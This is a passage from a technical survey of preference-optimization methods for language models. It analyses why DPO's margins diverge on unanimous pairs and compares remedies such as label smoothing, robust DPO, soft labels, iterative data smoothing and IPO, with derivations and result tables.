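Smoothing also biases estimates that were already finite, and more labels do not remove this bias. If a share $q$ of the judges chose the first response, the fitted preference is $(1-2\epsilon)q + \epsilon$. When eight of ten judges chose it and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the fitted preference is 74% instead of 80%, and $h$ falls from 13.9 to 10.5.

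### The exact likelihood of flipped labels

Smoothing looks like a model of annotators who make mistakes, but it is only an approximation to one. Suppose that a judge forms a preference according to the Bradley–Terry model and that an error then flips the recorded label with probability epsilon. The probability of the record is $(1-\epsilon)\sigma(u) + \epsilon\,\sigma(-u)$, so the exact loss is

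$$-\log\big[(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(u) + \epsilon\,\sigma(-u)\big]$$

The exact loss takes the logarithm of an average, while the smoothed loss in conservative DPO takes the average of two logarithms. Chowdhury and colleagues note that, by Jensen's inequality, the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the exact loss.

On a one-sided pair, this difference determines whether a finite optimum exists. The exact loss keeps falling as $u$ grows, approaching $-\log(1-\epsilon)$, or 0.105 at $\epsilon = 0.1$. If errors flip one label in ten, the best explanation of a unanimous record is still that everyone truly prefers the first response and no labels were flipped. Modeling label errors therefore does not solve the problem of separation, and the finite optimum comes from the approximation.

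### Robust DPO removes the bias and the floor

Chowdhury and colleagues object that both of these losses are biased: averaged over random flips, neither equals the DPO loss on the clean labels. They look for a loss $\ell$ that does, which means that $(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(u) + \epsilon\,\ell(-u) = -\log\sigma(u)$ for every $u$. Writing the same equation for $-u$ and solving the pair gives robust DPO:

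$$\ell(u) = \frac{-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(u) + \epsilon\log\sigma(-u)}{1-2\epsilon} = -\log\sigma(u) - \frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\,u$$

Conservative DPO adds a multiple of $u$ to the ordinary loss, and robust DPO subtracts one. On a one-sided pair, its loss falls without limit. These are the losses for one comparison at epsilon = 0.1:

| Logit margin $u$ | DPO | Conservative DPO | Exact flip model | Robust DPO |
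|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.198 | −0.169 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.507 | 0.111 | −0.618 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 1.000 | 0.105 | −1.250 |

Robust DPO's gradient makes the problem worse. In DPO, the weight on a comparison is $1-\sigma(u)$, which shrinks toward zero as the margin $u$ grows. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the robust weight is larger by $\epsilon/(1-2\epsilon)$, so at $\epsilon = 0.1$ it never drops below 0.125. A free margin then grows in proportion to the amount of training rather than to its logarithm. The same amount of training that takes DPO to $u = 10$ takes robust DPO to about $u = 2{,}756$.

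Robust DPO can still lack a finite optimum when a few labels disagree with the majority. If the first response wins a share $q$ of the comparisons, robust DPO fits a preference of $(q-\epsilon)/(1-2\epsilon)$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a win rate of 80% becomes 87.5%, which is the right correction if errors flipped 10% of the labels. But a win rate of 90% becomes 100%, which no finite reward difference can fit, and at 95% the loss again has no lower limit. Ordinary DPO has a finite optimum in all three cases.

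The correction works on average over label flips at a fixed margin, so it can help when many pairs share a few parameters and their errors offset one another. The errors don't offset in this way if the model can fit every pair separately. The loss also becomes noisier as margins grow. At epsilon = 0.1, random flips give it a standard deviation of $0.375\,|u|$.

Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem in their guarantees by assuming that the parameters have bounded length and the network's outputs are bounded, which bounds every margin. An optimum then exists, although for a one-sided pair it lies at the edge of the allowed range. Their bound on the estimation error contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest allowed logit margin, from about 11 at a limit of 2.2 to about 22,000 at a limit of 10. They also assume that the flip rate is known and that the features vary enough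 in every direction. Under these conditions, robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO on clean data, or about 1.6 times as many at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 25 times at $\epsilon = 0.4$.

Ordinary training does not impose such limits, so in practice early stopping has to provide them. The paper's experiments favour robust DPO over both alternatives. ROPO, another method for noisy preferences, adds a multiple of $\sigma(-u)$ to the DPO loss. That term also falls as $u$ grows, so a one-sided pair still has no finite optimum.

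### Soft labels

Developers who can estimate how strongly people prefer a response can use that estimate in the loss. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, Furuta, Lee and colleagues (2024) define a soft label $\hat p$ as an estimate of the probability that the first response wins. It can be the share of annotators who chose that response, or it can come from a scoring model. Replacing $1-\epsilon$ with $\hat p$ in the conservative loss moves the optimum to $\sigma(u) = \hat p$, so each pair gets its own target.

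Training on soft labels from votes is ordinary logistic regression on grouped data. If all three annotators agree, $\hat p = 1$ and the optimum is infinite again. Labels from a scoring model avoid this because they are rarely exactly 1, but they may come close. Furuta and colleagues found that on the usual preference data sets, most of their scoring model's labels were between 0.95 and 1. At beta = 0.1, a label of 0.999 puts the optimum at $h = 69$.

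*DPO-PRO* (2025) treats the preference probability as uncertain and guards against unfavourable values. This is equivalent to penalizing overconfidence on pairs with weak preference signals.

### Geometric averaging

Furuta and colleagues prefer a different use of soft labels. They replace the probability of the winner by a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, $\pi(y_1)^{\hat p}\,\pi(y_2)^{1-\hat p}$, and that of the loser by the same expression with the weights exchanged. They treat the normalizing constants as fixed. When one takes the difference of the logarithms, the exponents combine into a single factor, and the loss becomes

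$$-\log\sigma\big((2\hat p - 1)\,u\big)$$

Geometric averaging thus gives each pair its own beta. A pair with $\hat p = 0.5$ has no effect, one with $\hat p = 0.7$ gets 40% of the usual beta, and one with $\hat p = 1$ gets the full beta.

No choice of beta creates a finite optimum, so the margin diverges even on a pair where only 51% of judges prefer the first response. Margins on ambiguous pairs grow more slowly at first, but with a smaller beta, the margin must also be larger to reach the same loss. For a free margin with $\hat p = 0.7$, the logit margin stays below that of ordinary DPO until both reach about 3. After that it is larger, and it is about 20 when DPO's has reached 10. A margin of 0.85 would match the soft label.

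Furuta and colleagues accept this because they doubt that matching preference probabilities is the right aim. A model can predict preferences accurately and still write poor text, which they call an objective mismatch. They illustrate it with 100 actions whose reward rises steadily from the first to the last. The training data peak around actions 20 and 70. A policy trained with the conservative loss reproduces the preferences accurately, but its most probable action is still in the low-reward peak. DPO and geometric averaging move probability to the better actions. The most probable action matters for a language model that always picks the most likely next token.

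The conservative policy in this example still makes the tradeoff that the penalized objective specifies between reward and distance from the reference. DPO moves the policy further because it exaggerates the reward differences, which has much the same effect as lowering beta. A developer who wants a larger change can lower beta and keep the calibrated labels, so the example concerns the strength of the penalty and doesn't show that finite targets are a mistake.

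The language-model experiments used PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. The larger PaLM 2-L supplied the soft labels: it read both responses, and the probabilities it gave to the two possible verdicts became the label, averaged over both orders of presentation. Because labels on the standard data were so confident, Furuta and colleagues built new pairs with closer contests. One data set, Plasma Plan, contains about 60,000 pairs of plans for everyday tasks such as seeing a film. They also trained on a version without the confident labels, those of about 0.8 and above. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won against responses written by PaLM 2-L:

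| Data set | Before preference training | DPO | Conservative, soft labels | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.2% | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 62.6% | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 62.8% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plasma Plan | 47.7% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, confident labels removed | 47.7% | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

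The conservative loss falls furthest behind where the labels are least certain. This fits the objection, but it also fits a simpler explanation based on the size of the targets for $u$. If no label exceeds 0.8, no target exceeds 1.39, so at a given beta the policy has little room to improve on its starting point. Comparing the methods at equal distance from the reference policy would distinguish the two explanations.

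The conservative model predicted preferences best on average. All three methods classified pairs like those in training well, but DPO's accuracy dropped from 94.0% to 61.6% on pairs that compared PaLM 2-L with GPT-4. During training, DPO widened the implicit reward gap the most and the conservative model widened it the least. Geometric averaging fell in between, so it did restrain the margins in these runs, as the formula predicts for the early part of training.

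PaLM 2-L made the labels and wrote the baseline responses, and an instruction-tuned version of it judged which responses won. The gains may therefore partly reflect that model's biases. Furuta and colleagues also tuned beta separately for each method, and geometric averaging did best at 0.3, compared with 0.1 for DPO.

### Iterative data smoothing

A reward model can also supply soft labels for its own training. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) starts from an example of separation with three responses, where the first has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0. Judges compare the first and second a thousand times, but the first and third only once. The third response has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood puts its reward infinitely far above the first response's, and a policy trained on these rewards chooses the third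 response, even though its true reward is 0.

In each pass through the data, the method trains the reward model on the current labels, then moves each label part of the way towards the model's new prediction. For example, a label of 1 that moves 70% of the way towards a prediction of 0.6 becomes 0.72 for the next pass.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the effect to the relative speed at which the reward gap and the labels update. On a pair with many comparisons, the reward gap moves quickly and matches the observed win rate before the labels have changed much. On a pair with few comparisons, the labels move first, towards the initial prediction of 50%, and the gap stays small.

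For a one-sided pair we can work out where this ends. Let $u$ be the reward gap, $y$ the soft label, $a$ the step size for the rewards and $b$ the step size for the labels. In Zhu and colleagues' equations, with small steps, $u$ rises at the rate $a\,n\,(y-\sigma(u))$ and $y$ falls at the rate $b\,(y-\sigma(u))$. Since both rates contain the same difference, $u$ always equals $(an/b)(1-y)$. Movement stops when the label equals the prediction, which gives

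$$n\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big) = \frac{b}{a}\,u$$

This is the equation from the previous section for a normal prior with variance $a/b$. Iterative data smoothing therefore gives a free one-sided pair a finite gap that grows with the number of unanimous labels. With $a/b = 6.25$, the gap is the same as under the prior with standard deviation 2.5, for any number of such labels.

Zhu and colleagues instead prove that the only resting point is a gap of zero with a label of one half. Their proof requires at least one dissenting comparison. Their equations also give all comparisons of a pair one shared soft label, whereas the algorithm updates each label separately. In these simplified equations, even a pair with thousands of mixed results would eventually return to a gap of zero. The guarantee that such pairs match their win rates therefore holds only if training stops while the labels have barely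 moved.

The experiments compared iterative smoothing with ordinary labels on reward models with 125 million, one billion and three billion parameters. A larger reward model relabelled Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and served as the true reward. With ordinary labels, the loss on held-out pairs began to rise after one or two passes through the data, but with iterative smoothing it kept falling. The true reward of policies trained on the smoothed reward models also kept rising, while that of policies trained on the ordinary ones rose at first and then fell. After each pass, the implementation returned to the checkpoint that did best on validation data, so a form of early stopping may explain some of the stability.

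### Estimating how likely each label is to be wrong

A single epsilon treats a careful judgment and a careless click alike. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, ask which epsilon suits each pair. A hard label gives the right gradient on average but with a lot of noise, and a label of one half has no noise but ignores the judge. If a share $q$ of people prefers the first response, the smallest expected squared error is at

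$$\epsilon = 2q(1-q)$$

This is also the probability that two judges disagree. At $q = 80\%$ it is 0.32, and at 95% it is 0.095.

One label isn't enough to determine $q$ for a pair, so their algorithm groups pairs by the model's confidence and measures how often the recorded label contradicts the model's prediction. It uses that frequency as epsilon for every pair in the group. During the first pass, this is a fair test because the model has not yet trained on those labels. In later passes, a model that separates the data agrees with nearly every label, so the estimated epsilon shrinks and the cap loosens.

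Two methods from 2026 conferences estimate the flips themselves. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes FA-DPO, which uses a small logistic regression to predict each pair's flip probability. Its inputs are the lengths of the responses, how improbable they are under the model, and the size of the implicit rewards and their difference. Training alternates between this regression and the policy, whose loss is the exact flip likelihood.

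Compared with DPO, the exact likelihood mainly changes the effect of labels that the model considers improbable. Suppose that, after training on other pairs, the model gives a recorded preference a probability of only 1%. DPO gives that label a weight of 0.99, while the exact likelihood with a 10% flip rate gives it 0.07. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh describe the same effect in ordinary logistic regression, where extreme outliers have almost no influence on the fit. On a one-sided pair with a free margin, no other evidence contradicts the label, so the margin goes to infinity if the flip probability is below one half and to minus infinity if it is above.

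*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates each annotator's reliability using a statistical method, expectation–maximization. One step computes the probability that each label is correct, given the model's prediction and the annotator's reliability. The next step trains the policy with those probabilities as soft labels and sets each annotator's reliability to the average probability across their labels. Cao and colleagues point out that the loss resembles label smoothing at first, when the model's predictions are near 50%, and approaches the ordinary loss later.

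For a free one-sided pair and a reliability of 0.9, the first round gives $u = 2.20$, the same as smoothing with epsilon = 0.1. But the second round combines the label with the model's new prediction, which came from that same label, and reaches 4.39. Every further full round adds 2.20. If all of an annotator's labels are on such pairs, the estimated reliability rises as well, and $u$ doubles each round after the first. The method therefore ends up treating every label as correct, as ordinary DPO does.

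The labels alone don't identify the flip rate. If the first response wins 80% of its comparisons, the true preference may be 80% with no errors, 87.5% with 10% errors or 100% with 20% errors. Only assumptions that link different pairs can distinguish these cases. Xu and colleagues prove that their policy is consistent if the flip probabilities are accurate, and that the flip probabilities converge if the policy's predictions are accurate. Cao and colleagues likewise prove that their method recovers an annotator's true reliability if the model is perfectly calibrated, but a model that has separated its training data is not perfectly calibrated.

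In practice the policy shares parameters across pairs and training stops early, and under these conditions the reliability estimates can be useful. When Cao and colleagues added artificial errors to a data set, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. Mistral 7B trained with their version of DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 35.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.5% for ordinary DPO and 29.7% for DPO with label smoothing. That result used an initial reliability of 0.9. Starting at 0.75 or 0.99 gave about 31%, so more than half of the gain depended on that choice. On MultiPref, a data set with 227 identified annotators, the gain was three points for Mistral 7B and about four for Llama 3 8B.

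### Annotator error or only a cap?

Suppose that every pair has a correct answer and that each annotator independently gets it wrong 10% of the time. With one label and no other information, the label has a 90% chance of being correct, which is what smoothing with epsilon = 0.1 predicts. After three unanimous labels the chance is 99.9%, but smoothing still predicts 90%. That prediction stays right for any number of labels only if an error affects every label for the pair, for instance when a script swaps the two responses or all the annotators share a misleading instruction.

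Disagreement is different from error. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and if error alone explained their disagreement, the error rate would be 16%. But DPO interprets $\sigma(u)$ as the probability that a judge prefers the first response, so given a single label, the epsilon that matches this agreement is 0.27. Huang, Sharma and Mao's formula gives the same value if opinion splits 84 to 16 on every pair. Cao and colleagues cite estimates that 20–40% of pairs in modern data sets are "corrupted or inconsistent". This range combines error and disagreement, and would put $h$ anywhere from 14 to 4 at beta = 0.1.

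The Olmo 3 pairs have no annotator who could make an error. Smoothing can still limit the margin on these pairs, but epsilon then has no meaning beyond the limit it sets. The same is true when developers choose epsilon for the best validation score.

When a developer changes beta, epsilon should stay the same if it represents the annotators' error rate, but it has to change if its purpose is to cap $h$. For example, keeping $h$ at 22 after lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 would require raising epsilon from 0.1 to 0.445. As an error rate, 0.445 would mean that the labels were little better than coin flips.

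## How does IPO keep the log-ratio finite?

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss. On the pair whose preferred response won all $n$ comparisons, this loss is lowest when the log-ratio $h$ is $1/(2\beta)$, whatever the value of $n$. At $\beta = 0.1$, that is 5. Azar and colleagues derived IPO by changing the reward in the reinforcement-learning objective.

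### From log-odds to win rates

Their general objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $p(y\succ y')$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$, $\mu$ is the distribution from which $y'$ is drawn, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model with reward $r$, the average over $y'$ is $r(y)$ minus a constant, so this is the RLHF objective. A unanimous preference then produces an infinite reward, which no KL penalty can offset.

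IPO sets $\Psi(q) = q$, the identity function that gives the method its name. The reward of a response is now its average win rate $w(y)$ against responses from $\mu$, which lies between 0 and 1. With $w$ in place of $r$, the earlier formula for the optimal policy gives

$$h(y,y') = \frac{w(y)-w(y')}{\beta}$$

Two win rates differ by at most 1, so no log-ratio margin can exceed $1/\beta$.

Suppose there are only two responses, everyone prefers the first, and $\mu$ draws each half the time. Each response is compared with itself half the time, and its chance of winning those comparisons is 50%. The win rates are therefore 3/4 and 1/4, and $h = 0.5/\beta$. If the reference policy gives each response 50%, the optimal IPO policy gives the preferred one 51% at $\beta = 10$, 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% at $\beta = 0.1$. DPO would drive it to 100% in all three cases.

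### From win rates to a squared loss

Developers could estimate $w$ and use it as a reward for reinforcement learning. Azar and colleagues avoid this by fitting $h$ directly, with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\left(h(y,y') - \frac{w(y)-w(y')}{\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

The win rates in this loss are unknown, because a data set contains only labels. Azar and colleagues prove that replacing $w(y)-w(y')$ with the label $I$, which is 1 if $y$ won and 0 if it lost, changes the loss only by a constant. This holds even though the average label for a pair is $p(y\succ y')$, not a difference between win rates. It holds because $h$ is a term for $y$ minus the same term for $y'$, and both responses come from the same distribution, so when we multiply out the square, the labels matter only through each response's average label.

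Each recorded comparison enters the loss in both orders. With the winner first, the label asks for $h = 1/\beta$, and with the loser first, it asks for $h = 0$. The sum of the two squared errors is

$$\left(h-\frac1\beta\right)^2 + h^2 = 2\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \text{constant}$$

so the IPO loss for a preference pair is $\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$.

For $n$ unanimous comparisons, the loss is $n$ times as large but has the same minimum. If the step size is small enough, each step of gradient descent closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to that minimum. A free margin therefore settles at 5, sooner with more comparisons, instead of growing with the logarithm of training time.

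Published versions of the loss differ by a constant factor. The 2023 preprint by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues uses the formula above, and the conference version multiplies that formula by beta. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses $(\beta h - \tfrac12)^2$, which is the preprint's formula multiplied by $\beta^2$. All three have the same minimum, but at beta = 0.1 their slopes at the start of training are 10, 1 and 0.1, compared with 0.05 for DPO. A learning rate that suits one version may therefore not suit another.

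### Least squares has no separation

IPO is a linear regression on yes-or-no labels. Its fitted preference probability is the straight line $\tfrac12+\beta h$, which reaches 100% at $h = 5$ when $\beta = 0.1$, whereas the logistic curve reaches 100% only at infinity. IPO can therefore fit unanimous labels exactly with a finite margin.

In a linear model, a sum of squared errors reaches its minimum at finite weights for every set of labels, so separation cannot make the estimates infinite. If each response has its own score and the comparisons link all the responses, the fitted scores are also unique up to an added constant, whichever responses won. Firth's correction requires the same links. In a network, the total loss is at least as large as the squared error on any one pair, so a low loss keeps every training margin near the target.

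The drawback of a straight line is that it doesn't stop at 100%. Azar and colleagues' first experiment provides an example.

### Three responses in a fixed order

Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on small problems without prompts or text. In the first, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, once each. The policy has one parameter per response, and the reference policy is uniform. They trained with the Adam optimizer for 18,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, drawing nine comparisons at random for each step, and repeated every run with ten random seeds. DPO put nearly all the probability on A for every beta they tried, but IPO did not when beta was large.

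We can solve the IPO problem by hand. At beta = 1 the target for each comparison is 0.5, and with $s$ for each response's log-ratio the loss is

$$(s_A-s_B-0.5)^2+(s_B-s_C-0.5)^2+(s_A-s_C-0.5)^2$$

The three targets conflict because gaps of 0.5 between A and B and between B and C would put A ahead of C by 1. The best compromise is $s_A = 1/3$, $s_B = 0$ and $s_C = -1/3$, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 under the policy. The margin between A and C is 0.67, so the straight line predicts that A beats C 117% of the time.

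At beta = 0.1, all the gaps are ten times as large, and A gets 96.4% of the probability. So IPO can also produce a nearly deterministic policy, but beta now controls how close it comes.

### A response that nobody compared

In the next experiment's data, A and B each beat the other once, and C never appears. Azar and colleagues report that DPO again ignored the reference policy, while IPO lowered C's probability gradually as beta fell.

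The stated losses imply a different result, because both depend only on $\log\pi(A)-\log\pi(B)$. In a policy with one parameter per response, C's parameter cancels out of this difference and has zero gradient. The two labels balance at $h = 0$, where training starts, so C should keep its initial probability of one third under both losses and for every beta, apart from small fluctuations from the random batches.

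The reported curves would fit a data set that also contains a win for A over C. DPO would then drive C's probability to zero for any beta, and IPO would reduce it to 23% at beta = 1 and 0.3% at beta = 0.1. Azar and colleagues introduce the experiment as a case where one response never wins, which also suggests that the printed data set may be incomplete.

With the data as printed, the problem is non-identification rather than separation. An appendix to the same paper proves this for IPO by showing that when $\mu$ never draws the third response, every policy with the right ratio between the first two minimizes the loss. The paper's uniqueness theorem therefore assumes that $\mu$ can draw every response the reference policy can produce.

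Even with a finite target for $h$, a network's shared parameters can change the probability of a response that nobody compared. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) trained a small network on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, and DPO raised the probability of one uncompared response from 11% to 23%. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that the loss also doesn't directly raise the probability of a good response missing from the data, and a finite target doesn't change that.

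### Four responses and a cycle

The last experiment uses four responses with known preference probabilities. A, B and C form a cycle, and D beats each of them 75% of the time:

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Beats D | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 99% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| B | 1% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 38% |
| C | 75% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 44% |
| D | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 69% |

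Azar and colleagues report that at beta = 0.1, IPO favoured D but DPO favoured A. They attribute DPO's choice to A's 99% win rate against B, which counts heavily on the log-odds scale.

The IPO result follows from the formula, which gives D 78% of the probability under uniform sampling. The DPO result relies instead on a proof in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a Bradley–Terry fit to such data ranks responses by average win rate, which social-choice theorists call the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces this result to Zermelo. The ranking holds because, at the optimum, each response's predicted number of wins equals its observed number, and a higher score means more predicted wins. D has the highest win rate, so DPO should also put D first. Solving the equations numerically gives D more than 99.9% of the probability at beta = 0.1.

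Even if the general objective used log-odds as the reward, A's lopsided record against B would not put A ahead of D, because the average log-odds are 0.82 for D and 0.60 for A. A could rank first only if B made up more than half of the sampled responses, and IPO would then choose A too.

No preference in this example is certain, so DPO has a finite optimum that beta controls. D's share falls to 50% at beta = 1 and 27% at beta = 10. Of the three experiments, only the one with the fixed order clearly supports the claim that IPO prevents a divergence that DPO allows.

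### The remedies side by side

These are the optimal margins at beta = 0.1 for a free pair whose preferred response won every comparison. The last column gives the factor by which a single label changes the odds between the two responses:

| Method | $h$ after 1 label | $h$ after 10 labels | Change in the odds after 1 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Firth's correction | 11.0 | 30.4 | × 59,000 |
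| Cauchy prior on $u$, scale 2.5 | 9.8 | 32 | × 19,000 |
| Normal prior on $u$, s.d. 2.5 | 13.2 | 29.9 | × 530,000 |
| Label smoothing, epsilon = 0.1 | 22.0 | 22.0 | × 3.5 billion |
| IPO | 5.0 | 5.0 | × 148 |

IPO allows by far the smallest change, but this depends on using the same beta for every method. At beta = 0.023, IPO's target is 22, the same as label smoothing's at beta = 0.1. Like label smoothing, IPO has the same target after one label as after ten.

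### IPO as heavy label smoothing

IPO's target corresponds to a logit margin of $u = 1/2$. Label smoothing has the same optimum when $\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon} = \frac12$, which gives

$$\epsilon = \frac{1}{1+e^{1/2}} \approx 0.378$$

On one-sided pairs with free margins, IPO has the same optimum as DPO trained as if 38% of the labels were wrong. This holds for every beta, because both methods fix $u$ and beta only converts it to $h$. Few developers would choose an epsilon of 0.38, though they can compensate with a smaller beta.

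When judges disagree, the two methods use different scales. If a share $p$ of the labels favours the first response, IPO minimizes

$$p\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2+(1-p)\left(h+\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

which gives $h = (2p-1)/(2\beta)$, a straight line in $p$. For DPO, as Chen and colleagues also derive in their work on ranking accuracy, $h$ is the log-odds of $p$ divided by beta. At $p = 80\%$ and beta = 0.1, IPO multiplies the odds between the responses by 20, against about a million for DPO. The table gives $h$ at beta = 0.1:

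| Share choosing the first response | DPO | Smoothing, epsilon = 0.1 | Smoothing, epsilon = 0.378 | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 10.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 15.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 21.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 22.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The last two columns agree to one decimal place because smoothing with epsilon = 0.378 only fits preferences between 38% and 62%, where the log-odds are almost a straight line. The two methods differ visibly if we match them by changing beta instead. IPO with beta = 0.023 reaches a log-ratio of 22 for a unanimous pair, as does smoothing with epsilon = 0.1, but at 80% IPO gives 13.2 and smoothing gives 10.5.

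The two losses also respond differently to a margin far from its target, which matters when pairs share parameters. At $u = 10$, the squared loss pulls the margin back 19 times as hard as it pushes it up at $u = 0$. For smoothing with $\epsilon = 0.378$, the ratio is only 3 because the slope levels off. A few pairs with extreme margins can therefore influence an IPO fit much more than a smoothed fit.

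### One family of losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, place DPO and IPO in a single family of losses of the form $f(\beta h)$, where $f$ is a convex function that slopes downwards at zero. They treat preference training as binary classification, for which statisticians have long studied such functions. Some had already become methods for training language models, including SLiC, which uses the hinge loss of support vector machines. On a one-sided pair with a free margin, the shape of $f$ decides whether a finite optimum exists:

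| Loss | $f(u)$ | Method | Optimal $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-u})$ | DPO | none |
| Exponential | $e^{-u}$ | | none |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-u)$ | SLiC | any value from 1 upwards |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0,\,1-u)^2$ | | any value from 1 upwards |
| Squared | $(u-1)^2$ | IPO | exactly 1 |

Tang and colleagues write IPO with a target of 1 instead of 1/2, so their $h$ is 10 at beta = 0.1. For the same $h$, their beta is twice that of Azar and colleagues, which is easy to miss when comparing results. The equivalent epsilon for label smoothing becomes 0.27.

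They prove that a policy that minimizes any of these losses is also optimal for the RLHF objective with a reward model trained using the same $f$. IPO is therefore equivalent to fitting a reward model by least squares and then optimizing against it. Like the earlier result on DPO and RLHF, the theorem holds only if a minimum exists.

Near the reference policy, all the smooth losses in the family resemble IPO. Expanding $f$ around zero gives

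$$f(\beta h)\approx f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta h+\tfrac12 f''(0)\,\beta^2h^2$$

As the margin grows, the linear term lowers the loss and the quadratic term raises it. For the logistic loss, the quadratic approximation is $0.693 - u/2 + u^2/8$, which is lowest at $u = 2$. Early in training, DPO thus behaves like a squared loss with a target of $h = 20$ at beta = 0.1. The approximation levels off near this target and rises beyond it, while the real loss continues to fall. DPO and IPO differ in the tail of the loss, so a run that stops at small margins may show little difference between them.

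Tang and colleagues also compare the quadratic term, which averages $h^2$ over the pairs in the data set, with the KL penalty, which averages over responses sampled from the current policy. In an artificial example with mixtures of normal distributions, the quadratic term had several local minima, some far from the reference policy. Limiting $h$ on the training pairs therefore doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence. In their summarization experiments, the choice of beta mattered more than the choice of $f$.

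### One target for easy and hard pairs

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, objects that IPO has the same target for every pair, regardless of how strongly people prefer one response. That target is a logit margin of 1/2, which corresponds to a preference of 62%. If 55% of people prefer the first response, the correct margin is 0.20, and IPO's target is 2.5 times that. If 95% do, the correct margin is 2.94, and IPO's target is about a sixth of that.

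This applies to pairs with one label and a free margin, where no loss could do better from the label alone. IPO sets a target for each label, so if a pair has several labels, or if many similar pairs share parameters, opposing labels offset one another and the fitted $h$ is $5(2p-1)$. Pairs with a near-even preference then get a smaller margin than pairs with a clear one. The main limitation is that this scale compresses strong preferences, so a pair at 99% gets a margin of 4.9, while one at 90% already gets 4.

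Rho's alternative first trains a reward model to estimate each pair's margin, then multiplies that pair's DPO loss by a weight. The weight depends on a coefficient $c$, which is above 1 for close contests and below 1 for clear ones. If labels in both directions occur as often as the reward model predicts, the weights move the optimal $u$ for a close contest to $c$ times the estimated margin. If all of a pair's labels go in one direction, its loss has no finite optimum, and multiplying the loss by a positive weight doesn't create one.

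A fixed target can also leave a ranking wrong. By Chen and colleagues' condition, the policy ranks a pair correctly only if $h$ exceeds the rejected response's lead under the reference policy. If that lead was 20, an IPO policy at its target of 5 still favours the rejected response by 15, whereas DPO would eventually reverse the ranking. IPO's behaviour follows from its objective, in which the reward for winning is bounded and the penalty for a large change in the policy outweighs it. A developer who wants more rankings reversed can lower beta.

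### The penalty for exceeding the target

The squared loss also pushes down margins that are too large, even though the model already ranks those pairs correctly. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026) criticizes this in another setting, where models are trained to rank positive examples above negative ones. It recommends the squared hinge, which Tang and colleagues call the truncated quadratic, because that loss is zero for pairs the model has already separated well.

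In the example with A, B and C, the margin between A and C exceeds its target of 0.5, so the loss on this pair pulls A and C together and keeps the other two margins at 0.33 instead of 0.5. Under a truncated quadratic with the same target, the A–B and B–C margins could reach 0.5 and the A–C margin could reach 1 with zero loss. The probabilities of A, B and C would then be 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

The criticism applies only partly to preference training, because the size of a margin matters there as well as its sign. Like the clip in χPO, the truncated loss stops increasing a free margin once it reaches the target, but doesn't reduce it if other pairs raise it further. Whether the extra penalty is worthwhile depends on how often that happens, which the theory doesn't establish.

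### Dependence on the sampled responses

IPO rewards a response for its average win rate, which depends on the responses it is compared with. Suppose 51% of people prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and 99% prefer B to C. A beats both B and C, but under uniform sampling its average win rate is 51% and B's is 66%, so IPO ranks B first. A ranks first only if C makes up less than about 2% of the sampled responses.

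Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that this problem is general. For any fixed sampling distribution, there are preferences under which one response beats every other but IPO does not rank it first. Sampling suited to the preferences can fix this, but choosing it requires some knowledge of them. IPO always keeps the right order if preferences get no weaker as responses move further apart in the ranking, as in every Bradley–Terry model.

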